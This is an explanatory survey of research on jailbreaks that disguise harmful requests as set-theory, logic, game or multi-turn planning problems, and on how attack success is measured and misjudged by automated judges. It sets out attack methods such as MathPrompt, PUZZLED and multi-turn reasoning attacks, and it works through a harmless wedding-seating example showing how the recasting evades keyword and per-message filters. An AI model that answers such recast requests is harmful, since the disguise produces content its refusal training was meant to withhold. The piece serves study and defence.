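# Jailbreaks that recast harmful requests as mathematical, logical or planning problems

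## Refusal, jailbreaks and reasoning models

Developers train a large language model on a very large body of text, then shape it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. This second stage, called post-training, also teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as help with a crime or a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. Some jailbreaks use role play or strings of odd characters, but the ones described here present the request as a problem to solve, such as a piece of set theory, a proof, a game, or a plan worked out over several messages. Bethany, Nolazco Flores and colleagues rewrote harmful questions as mathematics in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Symbolic Mathematics* (2024). On average, 13 models gave harmful answers 73.6% of the time to the rewritten questions and about 1% of the time to the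 plain ones.

### Refusal training

The simplest kind of refusal training is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and mix the pairs into a much larger set of ordinary questions and answers. Training then raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the target answers, refusals included. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that making refusals about 5% of the training pairs is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

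Suppose a developer treats bread recipes as harmful and trains a model to refuse them. The training set pairs "How do I bake a loaf?" and many other phrasings with polite refusals. The developer wants the model to learn a rule about bread recipes, but the examples also contain a lot of incidental wording. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that models pick up on linguistic cues in the refused requests, and that some of those cues are harmless. The bread model might then refuse a question about the history of ovens. Researchers call this over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

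Real training sets are more varied than the bread example. NVIDIA describes one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), its report on an open model. The company took unsafe prompts from two collections about harmful content and two more aimed at common jailbreak techniques, then added safe prompts for balance. It also varied the refusals, so that a prompt about self-harm leads to a suggestion to call a helpline, and used a classifier to remove unsafe answers.

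Developers can train a model to refuse through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers, through training on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision, or through preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared these methods on three open models and found that the choice of method changes how the model computes a refusal internally. No method met all three of their goals: refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and refusal behaviour that small edits could correct.

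### Jailbreaks and black-box access

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave a definition of a jailbreak attack that still works well. Given a prompt P that asks for something developers trained the model to avoid, a jailbreak attack is an attempt to get an on-topic response to P by submitting a modified prompt P′. A model that explains bath bombs when asked about bombs has not refused, but it has not given the attacker what they asked for either, and Wei and colleagues labelled such cases "unclear". They did not grade how accurate or useful the on-topic answers were, a choice that later researchers revisited.

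Wei and colleagues assume an attacker with black-box access, who can send messages and read the model's answers but cannot see its training data or its weights (the numbers that training sets). The attacker also cannot change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation, but can still reword a refused request and try again. White-box attacks use the weights to calculate which characters to add to a request. Black-box attacks matter more for public services because any customer has the access needed to carry them out.

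Many of the attacks that recast harmful requests as problems use a second model. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) describes a set-up in which a helper model rewrites the request and the attacker submits the result to the target model, whose refusal is being tested. The attacker needs only ordinary API access to both models.

### Reasoning models and what their training rewards

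A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) call the pieces of this text "thinking tokens" in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* Special markers separate these tokens from the final answer. Developers get models to do this well through reasoning training. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

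A simple program can score answers in mathematics and code by comparing the model's final number with the known solution or running the model's code against a set of tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference version of itself.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how such rewards change a model. In the first experiment, the model wrote 16 answers to each question. A rule checked the final answer, and a second reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning inside the right markers. DeepSeek then compared each answer with the other 15:

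advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignoring the formatting reward, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce the correct answers and less likely to produce the wrong ones, but puts no constraint on the reasoning between the question and the answer. During this training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

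Under this rule, a refusal would earn the same accuracy reward as a wrong answer, because it contains no correct solution. The training questions were exercises in mathematics, code and logic, where there is normally nothing to refuse, so the reward carries no information about when to decline. This does not mean DeepSeek rewarded the model for answering harmful requests.

DeepSeek added safety training separately, when building the full R1 model. It collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" and used them to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. It used general data and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second round of reinforcement learning.

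Newer training recipes have kept safety data separate from reasoning data. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, safety is one of many categories of fine-tuning data, alongside competition mathematics, formal proofs and software engineering. The reinforcement learning that follows uses about 121,000 mathematics tasks and 22,000 coding tasks. For its larger successor, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the primary reinforcement learning stage uses verifiable rewards, and learning from human feedback comes later. By November 2026, reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded tasks was a standard part of post-training, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026).

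### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which a judge labels the target model's answer harmful. The judge may be a simple rule, a classifier or another language model, and the rate depends partly on how strict it is. For example, if an attacker sends 100 recast requests and the judge labels 60 of the answers harmful, the attack success rate is 60%. If a stricter judge labels only 40 of the same answers harmful, the rate is 40%.

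In practice, judges can differ far more widely. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A keyword judge, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, scored the attack at 96.0%. A language model following a stricter scoring guide scored it at 2.7%. They then looked at 50 answers from one of the target models and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English, without refusing or adding anything harmful.

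*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the stricter guide, which is meant to measure how much an answer would help an attacker. A refusal scores zero. Any other answer is rated from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and again for how convincing it is, and the two ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for persuasiveness therefore scores 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues required a score above 0.5, so they would have counted that answer as a failed jailbreak, although the keyword judge would have counted it as a success.

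The lower number is not always the right one. In the same experiments, a third judge, a fine-tuned classifier, gave an attack built on nested fiction a success rate of zero, while the stricter guide gave it 37.3%. Finding out which judge is wrong requires labelling the answers by hand. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) did this for 300 prompts and answers and found that a keyword judge agreed with the human majority only 56.0% of the time, against 90.7% for a large language model with a suitable prompt. Better judges have not eliminated the problem. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six widely used judges on 330 answers that were not refusals, only 73 of which were successful jailbreaks according to human labels. About a third of the answers that JailbreakBench's judging method counted as successes were not successes according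 to those labels.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write down how these errors feed into the reported rate:

expected rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly accepts × (1 − true rate))

If 40 of the 100 answers in the earlier example are truly harmful, and a judge flags 90% of those but also flags 40% of the harmless ones, it reports 36 + 24 = 60 successes.

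The choice of test requests matters too. Four sets recur in this literature:

- **AdvBench** comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which describes 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions; Souly and colleagues count 520 prompts in the popular version and note that 24 of them ask for the same thing.
- **HarmBench**, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text only.
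- **JailbreakBench** has 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless partner on the same topic to catch over-refusal.
- **StrongREJECT** has 313 requests, which its makers chose because leading models refused them and because a person could check the answers.

The name of a test set doesn't fully specify what a study measured, because the study may use only part of it. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used 159 behaviours from HarmBench. Mild requests also make any attack look strong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts on which models "failed" 31% to 52% of the time without a jailbreak. Some of the prompts were innocuous, such as a question about using adult dating apps successfully. Technical settings also affect results. Mazeika and colleagues found that with keyword judges, the permitted length of the answer alone could change the measured attack success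 rate by up to 30%.

The last thing to check is the number of attempts. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. Suppose each of 100 requests has a 20% chance of success on any attempt. One attempt per request gives a rate of about 20%. If the researcher makes five attempts and counts a request as successful if any of them works, the expected rate is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But if 20 of the requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the rate is 20% with either one attempt or five. Converting a single-attempt rate into a best-of-five rate therefore requires knowing how success varies from one request to the next.

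Published comparisons have mixed success rates from single attempts with rates from the best of many. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a study that reported 89% for its own method, based on the best of 392 answers, and 31% for a rival, based on a single answer. Repeating a plain request can also raise the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain AdvBench requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, and found no successes with one attempt per request, whichever judge they used. After 100 attempts per request, the success rate was 100% by the keyword judge and 50% by the stricter one, although some of the answers were incoherent.

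A success rate of 70% in one paper and 50% in another is weak evidence of which attack is stronger. Comparisons within a single study are safer, provided that the requests, the judge and the number of attempts stay fixed. The judge may still make more mistakes on one style of answer than another, for example when some answers are full of set notation and others are plain paragraphs. But a large gap between plain and recast requests under otherwise equal conditions is hard to attribute to the choice of test set.

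The bread model declines when someone asks how to bake a loaf. If it behaves like the models in these experiments, it may well write out the recipe when the recipe is the solution to an exercise. Why would a model that refuses a plain request answer it when it is set as a problem?

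## What it means to recast a request as a problem

Several kinds of jailbreak look alike from a distance. Researchers call an attack mathematical, logical or reasoning-based when it contains a rewritten problem, but also when it only has some symbols or a puzzle somewhere in the message. A recast request meets three conditions:

1. It asks for the same thing as the original request.
2. What it asks for is the solution of a problem, including any working that the problem requires.
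3. The model has to solve the problem to produce it.

The working counts as part of the answer because in some problems, such as proofs, it is most of the answer. An exercise with its answer printed underneath doesn't qualify as a problem, because the model only has to copy the answer.

People also restate problems for harmless reasons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, rewrote problems in mathematics, logic and code to see whether this made them easier for models. They accepted a rewrite only if it kept the facts, constraints and goal, left the correct answers and their format unchanged, and gave away none of the solution. A recast harmful request follows most of these rules but often changes the format of the answer.

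Their results show how much wording can affect a model's accuracy, even on harmless tasks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrongly judged one argument valid, then got it right when the researchers restated the premises in symbols. Across eight models, accuracy on the original problems ranged from 43.7% to 63.6%. The range rose to 80.0–86.4% when a problem counted as solved if the model got the original or any accepted rewrite right. Some of that gain comes from having more attempts, but extra attempts at the original wording raised accuracy much less. When GPT-4o chose rewrites from the problem text alone, however, accuracy fell by 5.6% on the problems it rewrote.

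### A wedding dinner in four forms

Suppose a couple want to seat six relatives at two tables of three so that nobody sits with someone they have fallen out with. Rosa has fallen out with Karl and Mia. Otto has fallen out with Karl and Lena. Paul gets on with everyone. The only way to do this is to seat Rosa, Otto and Paul at one table and Karl, Mia and Lena at the other.

Now suppose that a developer has trained a model to refuse seating plans, and has added a filter that blocks messages containing words such as "wedding", "relatives" or "table". The same request can take the form of a problem about sets:

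Let G = {r, k, m, o, l, p} and F = {{r, k}, {r, m}, {o, k}, {o, l}}. Find sets A and B such that A ∪ B = G, A ∩ B = ∅, |A| = |B| = 3, and no member of F is a subset of A or of B.

Here G is the group of relatives, F lists the pairs who have fallen out, and A and B are the tables. The conditions mean that everyone gets exactly one seat, each table has three people, and no feuding pair sits together. The translation keeps the number of guests, the quarrels, the table sizes and the single solution, but none of the filter's words.

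But the problem is also no longer about a wedding. The same sets could describe six computer programs that have to run on two machines, where some pairs can't share a machine. Without an explanation of the letters, the problem keeps the structure of the request but not its subject. It meets the condition of asking for the same thing only if something links the letters to the guests, and that may restore some of the missing words.

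First-order logic is a formal language for making statements about objects, their properties and the relations between them. Let F(x, y) mean that x and y have fallen out, and T(x) mean that x sits at the first table. The main rule is then:

∀x ∀y (F(x, y) → (T(x) ↔ ¬T(y)))

In words, whenever two people have fallen out, exactly one of them sits at the first table. Other formulas list the four quarrels and limit the first table to three people. These formulas only state conditions, and they become a problem when the model has to work out which people T must be true of. The filter finds nothing if the property is called T, but it would find a match if the property were named "SitsAtTable".

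In the game version, each relative is a player who picks red or blue. Players lose a point for every rival who picks the same colour, and everyone loses a point unless the colours split three and three. The task is to find choices that leave every player on zero, which is the highest possible score, so no player could gain by switching. The quarrels and the solution stay the same. This version needs no unusual notation, so a filter that looked for mathematical symbols would also miss it.

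The request can also become a plan built over three messages. The first describes Rosa's quarrels and asks who can't sit with her, which gives Karl and Mia. The second adds Otto's quarrels and asks where he and Lena belong. Otto can't sit with Karl, so he joins Rosa, and Lena joins Karl and Mia. The third gives the size of the tables and asks about Paul. The names and quarrels stay in plain English throughout, but no single message asks for the whole seating plan, so a filter that checks each message separately never checks the full request.

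In *Reasoning-Augmented Conversation for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an attack based on this principle that runs for up to three turns by default. They designed the reasoning tasks so that completing them would produce the harmful content. They also describe semantic drift, a common failure of conversational attacks in which the conversation moves away from the original goal and becomes harmless. In the wedding example, the user might end up asking how to mend a family quarrel, and the model would answer every question without producing a seating plan.

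Some filters look for a suspicious fragment instead of particular words. They work best on attacks that add a string of computer-generated characters to a readable request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) contrasts those attacks with "semantic" jailbreaks, which are fluent text with no short passage whose removal would make them fail. The colour game fits this description because deleting its scoring rule would leave an unfinished game, not a plain request for a seating plan. The set version has no removable fragment either, but its notation makes it look less like ordinary prose.

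The wedding example is unusual because the problem contains everything needed to solve it. Harmful requests often ask how to do something, and the request doesn't include the facts needed to answer it. A problem might ask for a sequence of operations that turns flour and water into a loaf without giving the oven temperature. The model has to supply the temperature from what it learned in training, and checking its answer takes some knowledge of baking, whereas anyone can check the seating plan against the list of quarrels. Bethany and colleagues describe how goals can become existence proofs, which show that something with certain properties exists, or optimisation problems, which ask for the best option. Solving such a problem can involve as much recall as deduction, because the model may have to supply facts that the problem leaves out.

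### The formal statement and the meaning of "same"

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Jailbreak*, state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem of its own:

maximise over 𝓕: Pr[M(𝓕(x)) ∉ Y_refuse]
subject to: Sim(x, 𝓕(x)) ≥ τ

Here x is the harmful request, 𝓕 is a method of rewriting requests, M is the target model and Y_refuse is the set of refusals. Sim scores how close two texts are in meaning, and τ is the lowest acceptable score. The attacker looks for the rewriting method that makes a refusal least likely while keeping the meaning close enough to the original.

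This definition is broader than the three conditions. It doesn't require a problem to be posed or solved, so a translation into Dutch could satisfy it. It also doesn't require the answer to be correct or useful. An attempt counts as a success even if the model seats Rosa next to Karl, because the model hasn't refused.

Peng and colleagues' comparison shows how large this gap can be. One of the rival attacks they tested used a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with another a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With five attempts per request, its success rate was 100% on all three models according to a keyword judge, but 2%, 31% and 29% according to a GPT-4 judge that assessed the content. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to encode and decode the text accurately and had produced answers without meaningful content. The formal goal requires only a non-refusal,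 so it fits the keyword judge's scores better than GPT-4's.

The similarity condition is also hard to check, because the result depends on how researchers measure meaning. Peng and colleagues translated their logical formulas back into ordinary language and compared the translations with the original requests using BERTScore, which measures similarity through numerical representations of the words. The average score was 0.946 for English and at least 0.898 for the four other languages. Three doctoral students in logic or linguistics also checked the translations in each language.

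Bethany and colleagues compared each plain request directly with its mathematical version. They turned each text into a vector, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.27, so a typical pair would fail a test with a threshold of 0.5. The requests may still have kept their meaning, because a model that compares texts can produce very different vectors for set notation and plain English even when they describe the same task. Translating the mathematical version back into English removes much of that difference, though a good translator may also repair a flawed formula.

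Researchers can also use a judge to check whether a rewrite keeps the original intent. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a Claude model to check four kinds of rewriting applied to 370 harmful requests. The model classified the intent as preserved in 91.9% of paraphrases, 93.8% of translations into Chinese, 94.1% of versions that mixed the two languages, and 82.4% of indirect or hypothetical questions. Some of the rewrites in this last group had softened a specific request into an abstract question.

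Losses like these can make an attack look stronger than it is. If 18 of 100 rewritten requests are now harmless, a model could answer only those and refuse the other 82, and a keyword judge would still give the attack a success rate of 18%. Zhou and colleagues argue that attack studies often don't check whether rewritten requests are still harmful, which may partly explain why some reported rates are so high. Their own figures are approximate, since the same model judged both the rewrites and the answers. Recasting a request as mathematics usually changes it far more than paraphrasing does, so the check matters at least as much for mathematical attacks.

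### Borderline cases

Seven related techniques meet some of the conditions but not all of them:

| Technique | Does it keep the request? | Is what it asks for the solution? | Does solving produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | Yes, if the model decodes it correctly | No | No |
| Surface notation | Yes | No | No |
| Fiction or role play | Usually | No | No |
| Word puzzle hiding key terms | Yes, once the model solves the puzzle | No, the solution is the missing wording | No, solving only restores the request |
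| Long harmless puzzle before the request | Yes | No | No |
| Harmful reasoning with a harmless answer | There may be no harmful request to keep | No | No |
| Camouflaged design task | Often unclear | Yes | Yes |

A cipher can look mathematical without posing a problem in this sense. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) includes attacks that encode text as chess openings or hide it in modified Fibonacci sequences, and classes both as encodings. The model has to decode the message, but decoding only recovers the original request. In the wedding example, decoding would recover the couple's question, not the seating plan.

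Surface notation leaves the model even less to work out. If someone put the couple's request inside set brackets and gave it a letter, every word would still be readable. In the mathematical encoding study by Zhang and colleagues, such formatting worked no better than the plain request. Other researchers classify such prompts differently. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which sorts jailbreaks into families, illustrates mathematical attacks with a readable request written as an equation to solve, which is surface notation under the three conditions.

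*Guarding the Guardrails* puts role play and fictional scenarios in a separate family, and for most stories the separation is clear. If a character in a novel explains how she seated her relatives, the model may have to invent the seating plan, but the plan is part of the plot and the story doesn't define a problem that it solves.

Games are harder to place, and the same classification puts a simple "let's play a game" prompt with role play. In *To Survive, I Must Defect*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. In their version, the model plays a character whose rewards depend on disclosure. The model can work out that its best move is to disclose something, but the rules don't determine what. In the colour game, by contrast, the winning choices are the seating plan. Sun and colleagues'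 attack has the form of a problem but has much in common with role play, and they call it "scenario-nesting".

Word puzzles come closer still, because the model has to actually solve something. In *PUZZLED*, Ahn and Lee (2026) hid three to six key words of each harmful request in a word search, an anagram or a crossword, and gave the model clues. The model had to find the words, restore the request and then answer it. In the wedding example, the hidden words might be "seat", "relatives" and "feuding". Solving the puzzle would recover the couple's question, but the model would still have to work out the seating.

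On the AdvBench requests, the attack succeeded 88.8% of the time on average across five models, counting the best of the three puzzles for each model. The rates ranged from 74.2% for Llama 3.1 8B to 96.5% for GPT-4.1. A GPT-4o judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 for harm, and a score of 7 or more counted as a success. On the same test, an attack called ArtPrompt, which replaces harmful words with pictures made of text characters, averaged 14.2%. Both methods hide words that the model must recover, so hiding words is not enough by itself to make an attack work well.

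A model that solves the puzzle in a PUZZLED attack has the harmful request in plain words before it answers, and could refuse at that point. When the request is recast as a set problem, by contrast, the model may never restate it. Unfamiliar wording is therefore a better explanation for why a model starts on the puzzle than for why it then answers the request.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) put a long, harmless puzzle in front of a harmful request. In their formal description, the puzzle is separate from the original request, so solving it reveals nothing about the request and removing it leaves the request intact. In practice, some of the prompts also tie the harmful goal to the contents of the puzzle, which is closer to recasting. A success rate for the whole attack therefore combines the effect of adding a puzzle with the effect of tying the request to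 it.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, look for harm in the model's reasoning steps. They start with an ordinary question and alter the instructions around it. An attack succeeds if the reasoning contains harmful content but the final answer still means the same as before. They report an average success rate of 83.6% on three commercial reasoning models. The model doesn't need the harmful content to answer the question, whereas in a recast request that asks for a proof, harmful content in the working would be part of the solution. In both cases, anyone who judged only the final line could miss the harm.

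Camouflaged wording is the hardest case to classify. Zheng, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2025), in *Behind the Mask*, wrote 400 harmful prompts that present dangerous aims as engineering or scientific design tasks, along with 100 harmless ones. The prompts are in plain language, and a keyword filter may find nothing wrong with them. Each one sets a design problem for the model to solve. One of the harmful prompts asks for a fast unmanned aircraft made from light, easily available materials. Zheng and colleagues list crashes in populated areas and use as a weapon among the prompt's hidden risks, but a hobbyist could send the same words with no harmful intent. The prompt has no earlier, openly harmful version to compare it with, so a similarity score can't settle whether it is a recast request.

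## Requests rewritten as mathematics problems

By 2024, researchers had shown that black-box attacks could hide a request in a story, a little-used language or ASCII art. MathPrompt, an attack by Bethany and colleagues, hides the request in a mathematics problem instead. Set theory, abstract algebra and symbolic logic each supply a different part of the problem.

Sets and subsets stand for the objects and kinds of action in a request. Group operations put the steps in order. Predicates, statements that are true or false of a thing, express conditions and goals. For a bread recipe, A could be the set of everything a cook can do, with one subset for mixing and another for heating. The expression g₁ ∘ g₂ would join two actions, such as kneading and then baking, and the identity element would stand for doing nothing. The predicate P would be true of any sequence of actions that ends in a loaf.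 The request for a recipe then becomes a request to prove that some sequence satisfies P.

The mathematics is less rigorous than it looks. Every element of a group has an inverse that undoes it, but baking a loaf can't be undone. A valid proof could also be two lines long and omit practical details such as the oven temperature. Bethany and colleagues instructed the target model to illustrate its solution with a concrete example, so much of the harmful content may come from that example rather than the proof.

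They began with 120 harmful questions, 80% of them from existing test sets and the rest written by experts, and had GPT-4o turn each one into a mathematics problem. The 73.6% average success rate covers 13 rows of results but only 11 models, because Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash each appear twice, once with Google's default safety settings and once with the settings turned off. Counting each model once, under the default settings, gives an average of 73.5%. With the settings off, the attack succeeded on one more question for Gemini 1.5 Pro and nine more for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

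HarmBench's classifier labelled the answers, and Bethany and colleagues compared its labels with human judgements on 100 randomly chosen answers. The two agreed on 87%. If the sample is typical, the true average success rate would be about 61% if all the disagreements were answers wrongly counted as successes, and about 87% if they were all missed successes, both far above 1%.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, a 2026 study, gives a better idea of whether the HarmBench classifier's errors raise or lower reported rates. It compared the classifier with human labels on 596 answers. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Those results imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of all harmless answers. At these error rates, a reported rate of 73.6% would mean a true rate of about 71%. The error rates can't be the same for every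 kind of answer, though. The classifier flagged only about 1% of the answers to plain requests, probably because most were refusals, which are easy to judge.

Bethany and colleagues sent the plain questions without the instruction that accompanied the mathematics, so the rise from 1% to 73.6% combines the effects of the mathematics and the instruction, however the responses are judged. Peng and colleagues tested the framing separately for a different attack, based on logic. When they kept the framing but put the original request back, success fell almost to the level of plain requests.

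### The embedding evidence

Bethany and colleagues attribute their result to a change in how the target represents the request. They cite the average cosine similarity of 0.27 between the plain and mathematical versions. They also plotted the vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to place similar items close together, and the two versions formed separate clusters.

The vectors came from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a public model for comparing sentences, not from any of the 11 targets. They show that this model represents the two versions differently, perhaps only because of the notation. Rewriting harmless questions the same way would test this. If a question about train times and its mathematical version also scored about 0.27, the low similarity would reflect the notation and wouldn't explain why models stop refusing. A more direct test would compare the internal activations of Llama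 3.1 70B, a target whose weights are public, on plain and rewritten requests.

### Surface notation against reformulation

MathPrompt did not show whether the symbols themselves got past refusal training or whether the request had to be rewritten as a new problem. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing six ways of encoding a request, and published the experiment at the Canadian Conference on Artificial Intelligence in May 2026.

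For three of the encodings, a helper model, GPT-4.1-mini, rewrote the request as a problem in set theory, formal logic or quantum mechanics. The quantum version represents people and conditions as states of a physical system, and the goal as a change or measurement of those states. The other three add surface notation by a fixed rule. One cuts the request into pieces and writes them as a sum, another puts the same pieces into a formula for conditional probability, and the last scatters symbols among the words, as in "How ∇ do I bake ∑ a loaf?"

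Zhang and colleagues tested the 159 HarmBench requests and 100 from JailbreakBench once each, with GPT-5-Nano as the judge. Reformulated requests succeeded 46.3% of the time on HarmBench and 55.9% on JailbreakBench. The rates were 11.0% and 8.8% for surface notation, and 10.0% and 7.1% for plain requests.

Those averages cover different sets of models. The reformulated and plain requests went to eight models, but the versions with surface notation went to only four: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B. Using only these four makes the comparison fairer, and it also widens the gap:

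| Version of the request | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Set theory | 60% | 71% |
| Formal logic | 59% | 66% |
| Quantum mechanics | 49% | 56% |
| Pieces written as a sum | 15% | 11% |
| Symbols among the words | 10% | 10% |
| Pieces in a probability formula | 7% | 5% |
| Plain request | 8% | 6% |

On these models, reformulation succeeds on average 56% and 64% of the time on the two test sets, against 11% and 9% for surface notation. The difference between set theory and formal logic is too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues say there is no random variation to report because they made the models' output as repeatable as possible. But the requests are a sample, and a different set of 159 would have given somewhat different results. For one model with a success rate near 50%, this sampling alone gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

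Within those averages, surface notation had opposite effects on different models. On HarmBench, writing the pieces as a sum raised the success rate from 12.6% to 30.2% on GPT-4o-mini but lowered it from 10.7% to 1.3% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A low score doesn't always mean that the model refused, either. *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (2026) notes that a harmless answer to an obscured request may mean only that the model didn't understand what the user wanted. A model could also treat the sum as a puzzle, join the pieces and return the finished sentence without acting on it. GPT-5-Nano had only two labels, so it would presumably have counted such an answer as a refusal. These explanations fit the low scores for scattered symbols much less well, because the request stays readable.

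### The repetition check

Zhang and colleagues also sent each message with its full text repeated. Earlier research had found that repetition helps models on tasks that don't require reasoning, so it might have been an easy way to strengthen the attack. They ran 56 comparisons, covering the six encodings and the plain requests on four models and two test sets. The success rate changed by an average of −0.46 percentage points, and 48 of the changes were no larger than 5 points. For the reformulated requests alone, the average change was −1.1 points.

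The largest change came from surface notation. On Llama 3 8B, repeating the HarmBench requests with scattered symbols raised the success rate from 6.9% to 20.1%. The higher rate is still well below the model's rates for reformulated requests, but the increase shows that a single score for surface notation can be unstable.

Reformulated requests are usually much longer than plain ones, and models might refuse long messages less often. But in the check, doubling the length of the plain requests lowered their success rate by an average of 0.5 points. This makes length alone a less likely explanation, although a repeated sentence is very different from a long problem with definitions, conditions and a goal.

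### What else could explain the gap

The biggest weakness in the experiment is that the two kinds of prompt came with different instructions. With the reformulated requests, Zhang and colleagues asked the target to solve the problem and illustrate the solution in concrete terms. With surface notation, they asked it only to decode the message and respond. They describe the request for an illustration as critical, because it turns the abstract solution back into something concrete. The versions with surface notation therefore lacked part of what made the attack work.

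A cleaner experiment would combine each of the two instructions with reformulated text, surface notation and plain text. Zhang and colleagues tested two of these six combinations, along with plain requests that had neither instruction. The case for reformulation would be much stronger if plain requests with the instruction to illustrate still failed about 90% of the time, but if half of them succeeded, the mathematics would matter far less than it seems to.

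Zhang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the two families differ in length, complexity and formatting, and that the gap can't be attributed to reformulation alone without further controls. In their conclusion they nevertheless call the depth of reformulation "the decisive factor", but the evidence better supports their more cautious statement.

The paper's appendix shows one request, for propaganda about who started a war, in five of the six encodings. GPT-4o-mini wrote the propaganda in all five, including the one with scattered symbols. These examples illustrate the encodings but can't show why reformulation succeeds where surface notation fails, because surface notation didn't fail on this request.

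The logical version also leaves much of the harmful intent in plain language, because it defines its predicates in English phrases that name the country and what it supposedly did. A reader can tell which side the answer should blame without proving anything. Yet Zhang and colleagues argue that reformulation makes the harmful intent "irrecoverable without solving the mathematical problem", and they propose a defence that translates such problems back into plain language before a safety check.

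They suggest that the quantum version did worse because its readable labels helped safety systems recognise the request. But the logical version did better, even though its English definitions are at least as readable. They also suggest that some models couldn't follow the physics, which fits these results better.

Wei and colleagues described two ways refusal training can fail, and either might explain why a model answers a problem even when it can read what the problem is about. In mismatched generalisation, a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its refusal training didn't cover. With competing objectives, the model's tendency to follow the task outweighs its tendency to refuse. Readable definitions suggest that the model can recognise the request, but they don't rule out mismatched generalisation. If refusal training included few requests laid out as proofs, the model may not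 have learned to refuse them even when every word is clear.

The judge could also have contributed to the gap. Zhang and colleagues used only GPT-5-Nano as the judge, with no human check. Small models can be poor judges. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, three small open models caught between 6% and 65% of harmful answers. GPT-5-Nano wasn't one of them, so its error rate could be quite different. If it missed the same share of harmful answers in every condition, all the reported success rates would be too low, but reformulation would still have a higher rate.

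Judging errors could create a gap between reformulation and surface notation only if they differed between the two kinds of answer. If the true success rate on HarmBench were 11% for both on the four shared models, the judge would have had to count about half of the harmless answers to reformulated requests as successful attacks to produce the reported 56%.

Automatic judges do make errors on roughly this scale. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, compared its own judge with human labels. The judge missed 16.4% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If GPT-5-Nano had wrongly flagged safe answers at that rate on reformulated requests, and never on the others, a true rate of 11% would have appeared as about 45%. In this extreme case, judging errors would explain most but not all of the gap.

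### EquaCode and the readable request

If reformulation works by hiding the request, an attack that leaves the request readable should do badly. *EquaCode* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2025) tests one such attack, which needs no helper model. It puts the request into a pseudo-equation whose unknown is the missing method, then asks the target model to fill in that unknown by completing a piece of code.

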